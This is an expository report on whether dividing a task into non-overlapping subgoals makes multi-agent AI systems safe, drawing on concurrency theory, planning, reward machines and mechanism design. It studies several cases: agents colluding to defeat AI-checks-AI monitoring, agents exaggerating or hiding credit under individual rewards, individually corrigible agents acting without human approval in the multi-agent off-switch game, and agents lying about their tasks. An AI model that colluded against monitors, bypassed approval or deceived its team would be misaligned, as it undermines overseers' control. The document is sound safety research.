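# Non-overlapping subgoals as a safety property of multi-agent AI

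## What it means for AI agents to have non-overlapping subgoals

AI systems working on one large task at the same time have non-overlapping subgoals when every part of the task is assigned to exactly one system, and no two systems pursue the same objective or change the same thing. Software developers already divide work among AI systems this way, partly for speed and partly to keep the systems from interfering with each other. The division also appeals as a safety measure, because systems whose work doesn't overlap would seem to have no source of conflict.

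*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of collaborative coding tasks, has two AI agents each add a different feature to the same codebase. In one task, both features involve serialization, the process that turns an image into data a program can store or send. One agent has to make images mutable, so that code can alter them after creating them, and the other has to add a backup to the serialization process. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and receives only its own feature's description, but the two can exchange messages. A standard tool then merges their edits, and the tests for both features run on the result. The features are compatible, since the benchmark's builders wrote a joint solution that passes every test.

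The agents' changes can still conflict. If both agents rewrite the same lines, the tool may be unable to combine their edits, which programmers call a merge conflict. If they edit different lines, the edits may combine cleanly but create a semantic conflict, in which the program fails because, for example, the backup code expects images in a form that the other agent's code no longer produces.

Now suppose a designer separates the assignments so that only one agent edits the serialization file and the other writes the backup in a new file. The second agent can reach the images only through an interface, here a function whose name, inputs and outputs the designer fixed beforehand. The agents can no longer make conflicting edits to the same line of code. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several copies of the company's coding agent together, recommends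 this kind of split, with a different set of files for each agent. But the backup still depends on what the function returns, and the function's behaviour can change even if its name and inputs stay the same. Khatua and colleagues call agreement on who edits which lines spatial coordination, and agreement on what the code should do semantic coordination. Dividing the files achieves spatial coordination, but the agents still need to agree on much of what the code should do.

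### Agents, orchestrators and parts

The word "agent" has no sharp boundary. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve it for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, and uses "principal" for whoever an agent acts on behalf of. The agents in the coding case are large language models with tools that let them open files, change them and run commands.

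An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a common arrangement in which a lead agent starts and manages specialised subagents. Each subagent has its own context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier results it works from. Context isolation means giving an agent only the information its own part seems to need. A subgoal is the part of the larger objective assigned to one agent. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and "clear task boundaries".

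A partition divides a task so that every part belongs to exactly one agent. This rules out parts with two owners and parts with none, and a part with no owner is easier to overlook. In the coding case, neither agent owns recombination, the work of joining the finished parts and checking that the whole runs, so the orchestrator or a person has to do it.

The benefit of a partition depends on coupling, the degree to which the best choice in one part depends on choices in another. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) gives an example with almost no coupling, in which one agent waters a garden while another goes shopping. The modules of a program, the components of an aircraft, and the routes of robots that share a floor are all coupled. The same paper treats an agent as the owner of one block of a shared solution, trying to improve that block while the others stay fixed. No other agent edits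 the block, but its quality still depends on the contents of the others.

Some ways of dividing a task therefore leave agents more dependent on each other than others do. Anthropic recommends splits such as market research on Asia and on Europe, or the visible part of a website and the server behind it once the interface between them is fixed. It warns against giving the planning, writing and testing of one feature to different agents. Although these jobs are distinct, they require almost all the same knowledge.

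### Four kinds of separation

A designer can separate agents' objectives (the outcomes each has to bring about), rewards (the scores or payments that training or deployment attaches to each agent's conduct), resources (what each may use or change), or information (what each can see). These are easy to confuse because they tend to divide along the same lines in a well-organized project, but separating one leaves the others unchanged.

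Agents with different objectives can still interfere with each other. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. No matter how different their jobs were, each accepted job would use capacity that the others needed. Economists call this an externality, a side effect of one agent's action on another's goal that the first agent has no reason to consider. Objectives can also be worded differently but name the same object, as when Anthropic told three agents to convert one program into three different languages and they sabotaged each other over the shared server.

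Individual rewards can make agents compete on a shared task that otherwise gives them no reason to. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers training in which several agents get one common task but each earns reward according to its measured contribution. An agent can then gain by exaggerating its share of the work, or by obscuring what it did so that no teammate can take the credit.

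Agents that use separate resources can still affect the value of each other's work. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes two Mars rovers that pass on opposite sides of a canyon. They share no equipment or ground and cannot get in each other's way. A photograph from either side has some value, but photographs from both sides may allow a better three-dimensional reconstruction, worth more than the two pictures separately. Whether one rover should spend time on its photograph therefore depends on what the other does.

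Keeping agents' resources separate can also mean several things in software. *CoAgent* (2026) lists three approaches in current systems: run one agent at a time, fix in advance which data each agent may write, or give every agent a copy and merge the copies afterwards. The worktrees described in Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* are copies of this last kind. They stop agents from overwriting each other while they work, but conflicts can still appear at the merge. Fixing what each agent may write avoids merge conflicts but doesn't restrict what agents read. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), a manager assigns each agent its own primary set of files, with no overlap between sets, but agents may still read or even edit files outside their set, such as a utility that the whole program uses.

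Agents can have separate information even when they have everything else in common. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) concerns teams in which workers read different documents and report to a lead agent. Suppose one document puts a company's revenue at 40 million dollars and another puts it at 45 million. Each figure looks unremarkable to the worker who reads it, and only someone who has both can see the contradiction. The workers have the same objective and don't compete for resources, but dividing the reading has still hidden this important discrepancy from them.

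Research on decentralised control drew several of these distinctions before language-model agents existed. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study teams that share a single global objective while no member sees the whole state of the world. Their conditions, for two robots, are roughly these:

- Transitions are independent if the state splits into two components and each component's next value depends only on its present value and its own robot's action. The joint probability is then a product, P = P₁ × P₂. An obstacle that both robots can push from opposite sides breaks this condition.
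- Observations are independent if what one robot senses does not depend on the other's state or actions. A flashlight that changes what the other robot can see breaks this one.
- The reward separates if it is a sum of local rewards, R = R₁ + R₂. The value of the canyon photographs is not such a sum.

If all three hold, and the robots' observations together determine the full state, the team's problem is equivalent to a set of single-agent problems that can be solved separately. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) studies an intermediate case, in which no agent can influence or observe another's state but a global reward function still couples them. The rovers fit this case, and arguably so do many well-partitioned software projects.

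Even these four separations may not be enough to prevent conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), written about power grids, names five recurring causes of conflict between agents: misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, fragmented authority, and timing. The four separations don't cover authority or timing. For example, an agent that has sole ownership of its file can still read another agent's file too early.

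### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by asking whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Traffic is safe if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but two drivers who want only to avoid a crash will crash if each follows a different rule. Agents have the same objective only if they want the same outcome, as teammates do when they win or lose together. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win are rivals, even though their objectives are symmetric.

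They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (one where objectives partly agree and partly differ) that is off the Pareto frontier, so some agent could do better without any other doing worse. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also a lake that everyone has overfished without hostility. In everyday use, conflict means agents with incompatible goals acting against one another. People who hope that separate subgoals will prevent conflict usually have this narrower sense in mind. The difference matters when comparing results, because a study can find conflict in the broad sense where no agent attacked anything.

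Collusion is cooperation that the designers or the public did not want. The classic case is sellers who agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to AI systems that may have no intention of colluding, and to agents whose interests agree completely but whose cooperation is harmful. Collusion complicates the idea that separation makes agents safe, because sellers in a market already have separate profits and stock, and those separate interests are what make an agreement worth having. Some safety methods also rely on one AI system checking another, and they fail if the two collude. Anderson points out that reducing one of the three dangers can increase another, since training that makes agents readier to work together may also make them readier to collude.

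Partitioning can also introduce conflict into a team that could previously only miscoordinate. Two coding agents that both aim at "both features work" have identical objectives, so the worst they can do is miscoordinate. If each is told to care only about its own feature, their objectives differ and conflict becomes possible. Hammond and colleagues think common objectives are most likely where one principal deploys several agents on a joint task, which is also where a designer is most likely to assign subgoals. How much this matters depends on how literally an agent takes its assignment. An agent that treats its subgoal as a contribution to the larger job may leave the other agent's code alone even when breaking it would help its own feature, but an agent that treats the subgoal as its whole purpose has no reason to hold back.

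### The safety claim, in three parts

This report examines the claim that if a designer divides a task so that no two agents pursue the same objective or may change the same resource, the agents will not fight, they will still complete the joint task, and the combined result will be safe. The condition does not specify the agents' rewards or information, so two experiments can both satisfy it and still differ a good deal. The three predicted results are also independent, so an observation that refutes one may have no bearing on the others.

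An agent that blocks another's work, undoes it or deprives it of resources while the partition holds would be evidence against the promise of no fighting. A weaker and more plausible promise is that agents with a partition will have fewer or milder fights than the same agents would have on the same task without one. Refuting that promise requires comparing the two cases. Telling an agent to stay inside certain files doesn't prevent it from accessing others, so a fight that starts when an agent crosses its boundary shows that the designer failed to enforce the partition. It doesn't show that an enforced partition would have failed.

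Parts that each pass their own checks but fail when joined count against a team on the joint task if a single agent or a closely coordinated team can complete that task. Khatua and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, giving both features to one agent and comparing its success with that of the pair. A team can fail this test without any conflict between its agents, for example when they never touch each other's files but deliver halves that don't fit together.

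The promise about safety needs a standard for the whole system, set in advance, such as no leaked data or no working recipe for a weapon. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every one of its agents has it. Anyone who checks the agents one by one and then declares the whole system safe is assuming that safety is compositional. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses the term "compositional safety failure" for cases where components that each passed validation interact to produce unsafe behaviour. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which a forbidden capability requires two ingredients and two agents hold one each. Hammond and colleagues give a more concrete example, in which separate systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules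 and synthesising chemicals might together design a dangerous compound that none could design alone. The systems in that example complete the task without conflict, and their smooth cooperation is part of the danger.

Some kinds of evidence test these promises more directly than others. A proof can refute a claim that something always holds by giving one counterexample, but it can't establish how often real projects meet its assumptions. Incentive theory from economics describes what a reward-maximising agent has reason to do, though language models may not maximise anything so consistently. Simulations with reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, show what behaviour those rewards produce, but in worlds far simpler than a codebase. Studies of human software teams draw on years of real projects, but people, unlike AI agents, can talk to colleagues in person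 and have careers to protect. Experiments that split reasoning into small isolated steps can measure whether errors fall, but they provide little evidence about conflict because the steps have no rival aims. Controlled tests of language-model agents are the most direct evidence, since an experimenter can hold the model and the task fixed and change only the division of work, though the results become outdated quickly as models improve. Reports from large projects and incidents show what happens at full scale, but they usually lack a comparison group and are often written by the company that built the agents.

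## Formal conditions for combining separate parts without interference

In the 1960s computer scientists wanted programs to finish sooner, and began to ask which pieces of work could safely run side by side. Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, gave conditions under which a computer can run two successive parts of a program at the same time and still produce the same results. The conditions use two sets for each part: the read set R, which holds everything the part reads, and the write set W, which holds everything it changes. The two parts can run together if three intersections are empty:

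- W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅: nothing that both parts change.
- W₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅: nothing that part 1 changes and part 2 reads.
- R₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅: nothing that part 1 reads and part 2 changes.

If all three conditions hold, the pair is determinate, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs, however the computer interleaves the steps. Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes on operating systems give an example of a pair that breaks them. One program sets x to 2 and then y to x − 1, while the other sets x to 3 and then y to x + 1. Running one after the other gives either x = 3 and y = 4, or x = 2 and y = 1. Interleaving their steps can also give x = 2 and y = 3, or x = 3 and y = 2, which neither order could produce.

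Giving each agent its own files guarantees only that W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅. The two coding agents from the serialization task, one with the images file and one with the backup file, could still interfere if nobody had fixed the interface between them. For example, the first agent might rename a function in the images file that the backup code calls. The write sets are disjoint, but the second agent has to read the images file to know what to call, so W₁ ∩ R₂ contains that file and the conditions fail. The program works if the second agent reads the file after the renaming, but if it reads the file earlier, the backup code calls a function that no longer exists.

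Separate copies of the code don't help here. An agent working in a copy made before the renaming sees only the old name, so the result no longer depends on timing, but the merged program is wrong every time until someone repairs it.

Interference can occur even when only one of the two programs changes shared data. In an example from a longer version of the notes, Temple University's *CIS 4307*, one program moves 100 dollars from an account with 1,000 dollars to an account with 2,000, while another prints both balances. If the second program reads the first account after the withdrawal and the second account before the deposit, it prints 900 and 2,000, and 100 dollars seem to be missing. An agent that audits or summarises its teammates' unfinished work could make the same mistake.

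Bernstein's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two programs that both set x to 1 violate W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅, but x always ends up as 1. Temple University calls the conditions "informative but too demanding", because people usually want programs that share data. The usual remedy is synchronisation, which restricts the order of steps. A precedence graph shows which steps have to wait for which others. Temple University draws one for a six-line calculation and assigns each line to exactly one of two processors, but each processor still has to wait for the other at one point. The same kind of graph can describe a recorded run of language-model agents.

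Checking the wrong pair of operations can also miss interference. Suppose one program stores a result in A and then sets a flag B to 1, while another program waits for the flag and then reads A. The two assignments use different variables, so they satisfy Bernstein's conditions, and an optimising compiler may reorder them. The waiting program can then see the flag before the result is stored. A designer who checks two agents only against each other can make the same mistake if a third agent or an outside user relies on the order in which they work.

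### Ownership in separation logic

Comparing lists of names can also miss an overlap, because two names may refer to the same thing, which programmers call aliasing. O'Hearn's *Resources, Concurrency and Local Reasoning* notes that checks on a program's text can't rule out interference once the program uses pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. Two AI agents could have a similar problem if their settings listed one database under different names.

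Separation logic, a method of proving programs correct that Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed, avoids this by reasoning about the memory itself. Its basic statement, {P} C {Q}, means that if program C starts in a state where P is true, C uses only memory that P covers (apart from any it newly allocates), and Q is true if C finishes. The formula P₁ * P₂ is true when memory splits into two non-overlapping portions, with P₁ true of one and P₂ true of the other. The rule for running two programs in parallel, as given in MPI-SWS's *Concurrency & Local Reasoning*, is:

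If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}.

The rule has two side conditions. C₂ must not modify any variable that occurs in P₁, C₁ or Q₁, and C₁ must not modify any variable that occurs in P₂, C₂ or Q₂. The star separates the memory that the programs reach through pointers, and the side conditions prevent the programs from interfering through named variables. For example, if C₁ writes 1 at address 10 and C₂ writes 2 at address 20, we can use the rule to prove that both values are in memory when both programs finish.

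The rule guarantees that two programs with separate correctness proofs stay correct when they run together, so nobody has to examine the many ways their steps might interleave. O'Hearn (2019) calls the resources that a component accesses its "footprint". Under a companion rule, the frame rule, a proof about the footprint remains valid whatever else the memory contains.

The rule gives no such assurance in the renaming case. Both agents use the images file, so P₁ and P₂ must both cover it. P₁ * P₂ would then require the same file to lie in two non-overlapping portions of memory, which no starting state can satisfy.

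Even when the rule applies, it proves only Q₁ * Q₂, and a designer might have chosen Q₁ and Q₂ badly. Suppose Q₁ is "the function returns the image as data" and Q₂ is "the backup saves whatever the function returns". Both can be true of a backup that nobody can restore. The proof would show that the agents don't interfere with each other, but the joint task would still have failed. Likewise, the proof establishes safety only if Q₁ and Q₂ together imply the safety standard.

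*Independence and Concurrent Separation Logic* describes processes that can transfer ownership of memory locations as they run, but always own disjoint sets of locations and act only on what they own. Each shared resource has an invariant, a condition that must be true whenever no process holds the resource. A process that acquires the resource may break the invariant temporarily, but must restore it before releasing the resource. O'Hearn (2009), in *Concurrent Separation Logic*, links this style of reasoning to Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 principle that processes should be treated as independent except during rare moments of explicit communication. For AI agents, this suggests that a shared file can change owners during a project, as long as it has one owner at a time and passes an agreed test at each handover.

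### Subgoals that undo each other

Researchers in automated planning ran into a different problem in the early 1970s. Their programs divided a goal into subgoals and achieved them one at a time, and Gerald Sussman described a simple task on which this method fails. Blocks A and B start on the table, with block C on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

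If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off B, undoing the first subgoal, before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B on C" instead, it can put B on C in one move. But C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of the stack, and the planner can't reach it without taking B off C.

The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Moving C is part of achieving "A on B", so the planner has to start that subgoal, switch to "B on C", and then return to the first. If two agents each owned one subgoal and restored it whenever the other broke it, they could keep undoing each other's work forever. This would be miscoordination, though it might look like conflict, because the subgoals are compatible and the finished tower satisfies both.

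In *Planning as Search* (1987), Richard Korf distinguished three kinds of subgoals. They are independent if each action affects progress on only one of them. They are serializable if a planner can achieve them one after another in some order without undoing an earlier one, and non-serializable if no such order exists. In a Rubik's Cube, for instance, a player usually has to disturb pieces already in place to position the rest. Whether an order works can also depend on how an agent reaches its subgoal. In the blocks example, "B on C" can safely come first if the agent begins by moving C to the table, but that subgoal doesn't require the extra move. If each agent takes the shortest route to its own subgoal, neither order works.

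Independence makes planning much easier. A ten-step plan with ten possible actions at each step has 10¹⁰ possible sequences. If the problem splits into two independent halves, each with five steps and five possible actions at each step, there are only 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250. With serializable subgoals, the agents may have to take turns, which loses much of the speed expected from working in parallel. Assigning each subgoal to a different agent doesn't make the subgoals independent.

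### The cost of ignoring weak coupling

In most large tasks, the parts depend on each other to some extent. Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. He gave the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Uneven temperatures even out between the cubicles in a room within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their aggregate behaviour, just as a room is affected by the average temperature next door.

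Simon's idea, which also underlies modular design in software, suggests that how long agents can safely work apart depends on how strongly their parts interact. A simple model shows what they lose by ignoring the interaction altogether. Let x and y be the amounts of a shared server that two agents use, and let the team's score be

f(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − 2cxy, with 0 ≤ c < 1.

Each agent's own work goes best with one unit of the server. The last term is the coupling, a penalty that grows when both agents use a lot. If they ignore it, they choose x = y = 1 and score −2c. Setting both derivatives to zero gives x = 1 − cy and y = 1 − cx, so the joint optimum is x = y = 1/(1 + c), with a score of −2c/(1 + c). Ignoring the coupling therefore lowers the score by 2c²/(1 + c).

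The agents can recover some of this loss by communicating. If each learns the other's choice once and adjusts its own to suit, both move from 1 to 1 − c, and the remaining loss is c² times the original.

| Coupling c | Best x and y | Loss if both ignore the coupling | Loss after one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

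Raising the coupling c from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the loss about eighteenfold. Stronger coupling also makes communication less effective. One exchange removes 99% of the loss at c = 0.1 but only 19% at c = 0.9, where the agents need many rounds to get close to the best answer. It therefore makes sense to split weakly coupled work between agents that occasionally exchange messages, but strongly coupled work may be better left to one agent.

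The agents in this model share a goal and never work against each other, so the loss is purely a failure on the joint task. Small mistakes in the model cause only small losses, whereas in most software they can do much more damage. In the renaming case, the agents' files might have shared only one function call, but one wrong name was enough to break the backup.

### When finishing every part finishes the task

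For tasks at which a team either succeeds or fails, *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which the team is sure to succeed if every agent finishes its own part. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, with a finite set of states and events that move the task from one state to another. In the version used here, the reward is 1 on completion and 0 before that.

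The main example has three agents on a grid. Agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a coloured region blocks each agent's path until someone presses the button of the same colour. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach the green button. Pressing the green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at the red button, which two agents must press at the same time. Pressing the red button opens agent 1's path to the goal.

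To divide the task, the designer decides which events each agent can observe. Agent 1 gets the yellow button, the red button and the goal. Merging all the states that agent 1 can't tell apart leaves a smaller reward machine for its part: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal. The designer does the same for the other agents, and then checks whether the smaller machines running side by side are bisimilar to the original, meaning that each can match every sequence of transitions and rewards in the other. A standard algorithm can do the checking. If the machines pass, then for every sequence of events ξ,

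R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

Here R(ξ) = 1 means that the sequence ξ completes the team's task, Pᵢ(ξ) is the part of the sequence that agent i can observe, and Rᵢ is agent i's machine.

Some divisions fail the check. For example, if the designer leaves the yellow button out of agent 1's events, pressing it is no longer part of agent 1's job, but agent 2 can't get past the yellow region until someone presses it. Neary and colleagues suggest repairing a failed division by letting agents observe more events. In the division that works, agents 1 and 2 both observe the yellow button, agents 2 and 3 the green one, and all three the red one. Agents that share an event must also confirm with each other that it has happened before they move on. The agents do different work but share a lot of information, so a designer who isolates each agent's context too strictly could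 lose the guarantee.

Agents that usually finish their parts may still make an unreliable team. Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i's part gets done, and V the probability that the whole task does. For N agents, the same conditions give

max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

If ten agents each succeed 95% of the time, the team's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is lowest if the agents fail on different occasions and highest if they all fail together.

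Neary and colleagues used the division to train each agent alone, with random signals simulating its teammates' events. In a task where two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, the team learned more than ten times faster than a single controller for both. With ten agents, theirs was the only one of the three methods tested that learned to complete the task. However, the proofs and the training both assume that the agents' transitions are independent, which means no agent can interfere with another.

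The check can also reject a division that would have worked. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) describe two agents that have to start a generator during a flood. Agent 1 closes a pipe and unlocks a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked and then powers the generator. If agent 2 does this before agent 1 has closed the pipe, the team enters an unsafe state and can no longer succeed, even though agent 2 did exactly what its part required. Agent 2 can observe the door but not the pipe, so the division fails the check. The agents could still succeed if agent 1 closed the pipe before unlocking the door. Corazza and colleagues propose a more permissive check that accounts for known causal relations between events, and prove that it accepts every division the original check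 accepts.

Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, drop the assumption that agents can't get in each other's way. Two of their three robots have to meet at a headquarters, and then the team has to visit a yellow station and a red station, both in a hazardous region that has room for only one robot at a time. If one robot is assigned the yellow station and another the red, the first has no reason to leave once it reaches the yellow station, because its part is finished, so the other can't get in. The two parts don't overlap and together make up the whole task, but completing the first keeps the other robot from completing the second.

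Shah and colleagues let the team learn which division to use. Their program generates ten candidate divisions that pass the bisimilarity check, tries them during training, and gradually favours those on which the agents do well. Each agent can also see how far the overall task has progressed, and receives a small reward when the team finishes. When the researchers removed the view of the overall task, the robots mostly failed at the repairs. Agents in a simulated kitchen with a narrow corridor also learned more slowly and less reliably without it. In settings where the agents couldn't obstruct each other, removing it made little difference.

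These results still support dividing the work. Agents that trained on the undivided task did worst in every setting. Shah and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the overall reward arrives, and note that a shared reward goes even to a robot that stood still while the others worked. Separate subgoals gave each agent a clearer signal, but agents that could block each other also needed to know about the rest of the task. The experiments used small grids and a simulated kitchen, so they are better evidence that agents that have finished their subgoals can block others than of how often this happens in real projects.

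### Corrigible agents that are incorrigible together

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, modify it or shut it down. Anderson lists it among the safety properties that are not compositional. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are corrigible alone can be incorrigible together.

The formal conditions build on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure of u. The person knows u but doesn't always choose well, and approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more random decisions. An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as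 both acting and switching off.

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to wait, because the person may stop an action that would have done harm. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With σ = β = 1, μ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is above 0.5, the agent is confident enough that its action is good to act without asking.

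Now let two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, under one human manager. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns u₁ or u₂. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is mildly optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and equally pessimistic about the other, with a mean of −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. The payoffs that the agents expect are as follows, with agent 1's first in each cell:

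| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 if it acted instead. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it does better to act too. Both acting is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of non-random choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Each agent acts because waiting would give the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. When both act, agent 1 expects 0.49 less than if both had waited, and agent 2 expects 0.30 less.

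These agents have a clean partition, since each controls only its own campaign. They also share the same true payoff, the firm's profit, and disagree only about which campaign is good. But the value of launching one campaign depends on whether the other runs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears when the joint payoff is a plain sum, u₁ + u₂. The other agent's contribution is the same whether an agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out when the agent compares those options. Two agents that are each corrigible alone are then corrigible together, and the same reasoning extends to any number of agents.

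Small departures from a sum can break this. Suppose the joint payoff is u₁ + u₂ + 0.15, because the campaigns help each other slightly, and agent 1's mean for its own campaign is 0.4. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign adds an expected 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so agent 1 acts too. In the server model, weak coupling reduced performance only slightly, but here it changes whether an agent asks permission. An agent with a mean of 0.1 would still wait in the same situation, so agents well inside the limit can tolerate some coupling.

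An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which the agents' payoffs do differ. Two nations' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium because a system that acted alone would reduce its nation's payoff from 6 to 4. Both acting is also an equilibrium because a system that waited alone would reduce its nation's payoff from 3 to 2. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as corrigible only if it has no equilibrium in which an agent prefers not to wait, so this pair fails. Whether each system would act depends on what it expects the other to do.

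The main analysis assumes that there are two agents and one overseer, and that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Those beliefs don't change, and each agent chooses whatever maximises its expected payoff. If the agents were certain of every payoff and the overseer never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as any other choice. Communication could help the agents agree to wait, though Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents might also use it to mislead each other. The analysis also assumes that the agents can override the off-switch. If the firm's software refused to launch any campaign without the manager's approval, neither agent could act first, whatever it believed about the other.

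## Incentives under divided and shared goals in economics and mechanism design

The two advertising agents in the off-switch game acted without asking because the value of one campaign depended on whether the other ran. Economists describe this dependence with payoff functions. If n agents choose actions a₁, …, aₙ, agent i's payoff is uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ). Agent j imposes an externality on agent i if changing aⱼ alone can change uᵢ.

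Suppose there are no externalities, so each agent's payoff uᵢ depends only on its own action aᵢ. Each agent then has an action that is best for it whatever the others do, and all the agents can get their highest possible payoffs at once. No agent can gain by blocking, threatening or misleading another, or by helping it.

Giving agents separate files doesn't make their payoffs independent, because payoffs can also depend on things nobody thought to assign. Suppose two agents have separate jobs on one machine. Running at full speed raises an agent's own payoff by 1 but slows the other's job, which lowers the other's payoff by 2. Each agent does better at full speed whatever the other does, so both run at full speed and end up with −1, when both would have had 0 by holding back. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, though neither agent has attacked the other.

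### Settings where agents can't get in each other's way

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. The right rules depend on how the agents can affect each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, use a classification that also appears in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994):

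- In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a set of tasks and can complete them alone, at a cost that doesn't depend on what the others are doing. Examples are sending faxes, querying a database and delivering letters.
- In a state-oriented domain, agents want to bring the world into particular states, and their actions have side effects. If one robot wants an orange block on top of a blue one and another wants the blue block on top, no state satisfies both.
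- In a worth-oriented domain, agents rate states as better or worse, so they can settle on a state that gives each of them part of what it wants.

Every task-oriented domain is also state-oriented, and every state-oriented domain is also worth-oriented, but only task-oriented domains rule out interference by definition. A shared codebase is usually worth-oriented, because one agent's edit changes the program that the others work on, and some versions of the program are better than others. A designer who gives each agent its own files and keeps the interfaces between them fixed is trying to make the codebase task-oriented. This works only if each agent can finish its part with the same effort whatever its teammates do.

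Agents that can't interfere with each other may still waste effort by keeping to their original assignments. Suppose two agents each have faxes for London and Paris, and each connection to a city costs 1. If each agent sends its own faxes, they pay 2 each. If one sends everything for London and the other everything for Paris, they pay 1 each, and every fax still has exactly one sender.

To arrange such a swap, agents have to tell each other their tasks, and an agent may gain by lying. Suppose two postal agents each face a round trip of 8 kilometres. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, so each expects to travel 4 kilometres. But suppose agent 1 hides a letter, so that its round appears to be only 6 kilometres. It can then plausibly refuse to travel 8, so agent 2 has to deliver all the declared letters, and agent 1 travels only 2 kilometres to deliver the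 hidden one.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents cannot gain by lying when the domain is concave and they use all-or-nothing deals, in which a weighted coin toss decides who does all the work. A domain is concave if adding tasks to a set never adds more work than adding the same tasks to a smaller set contained in it. Sending faxes and querying databases meet this condition, but delivering letters does not always meet it.

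How much honesty matters depends on who designed the agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that a single designer who knows a good rule can build it into every agent. When agents come from different designers, a rule lasts only if each agent does best by following it. Incentive theory also applies even when one company runs ten copies of the same model, if training has given the copies rewards that conflict with the company's rules.

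### The case for a single owner

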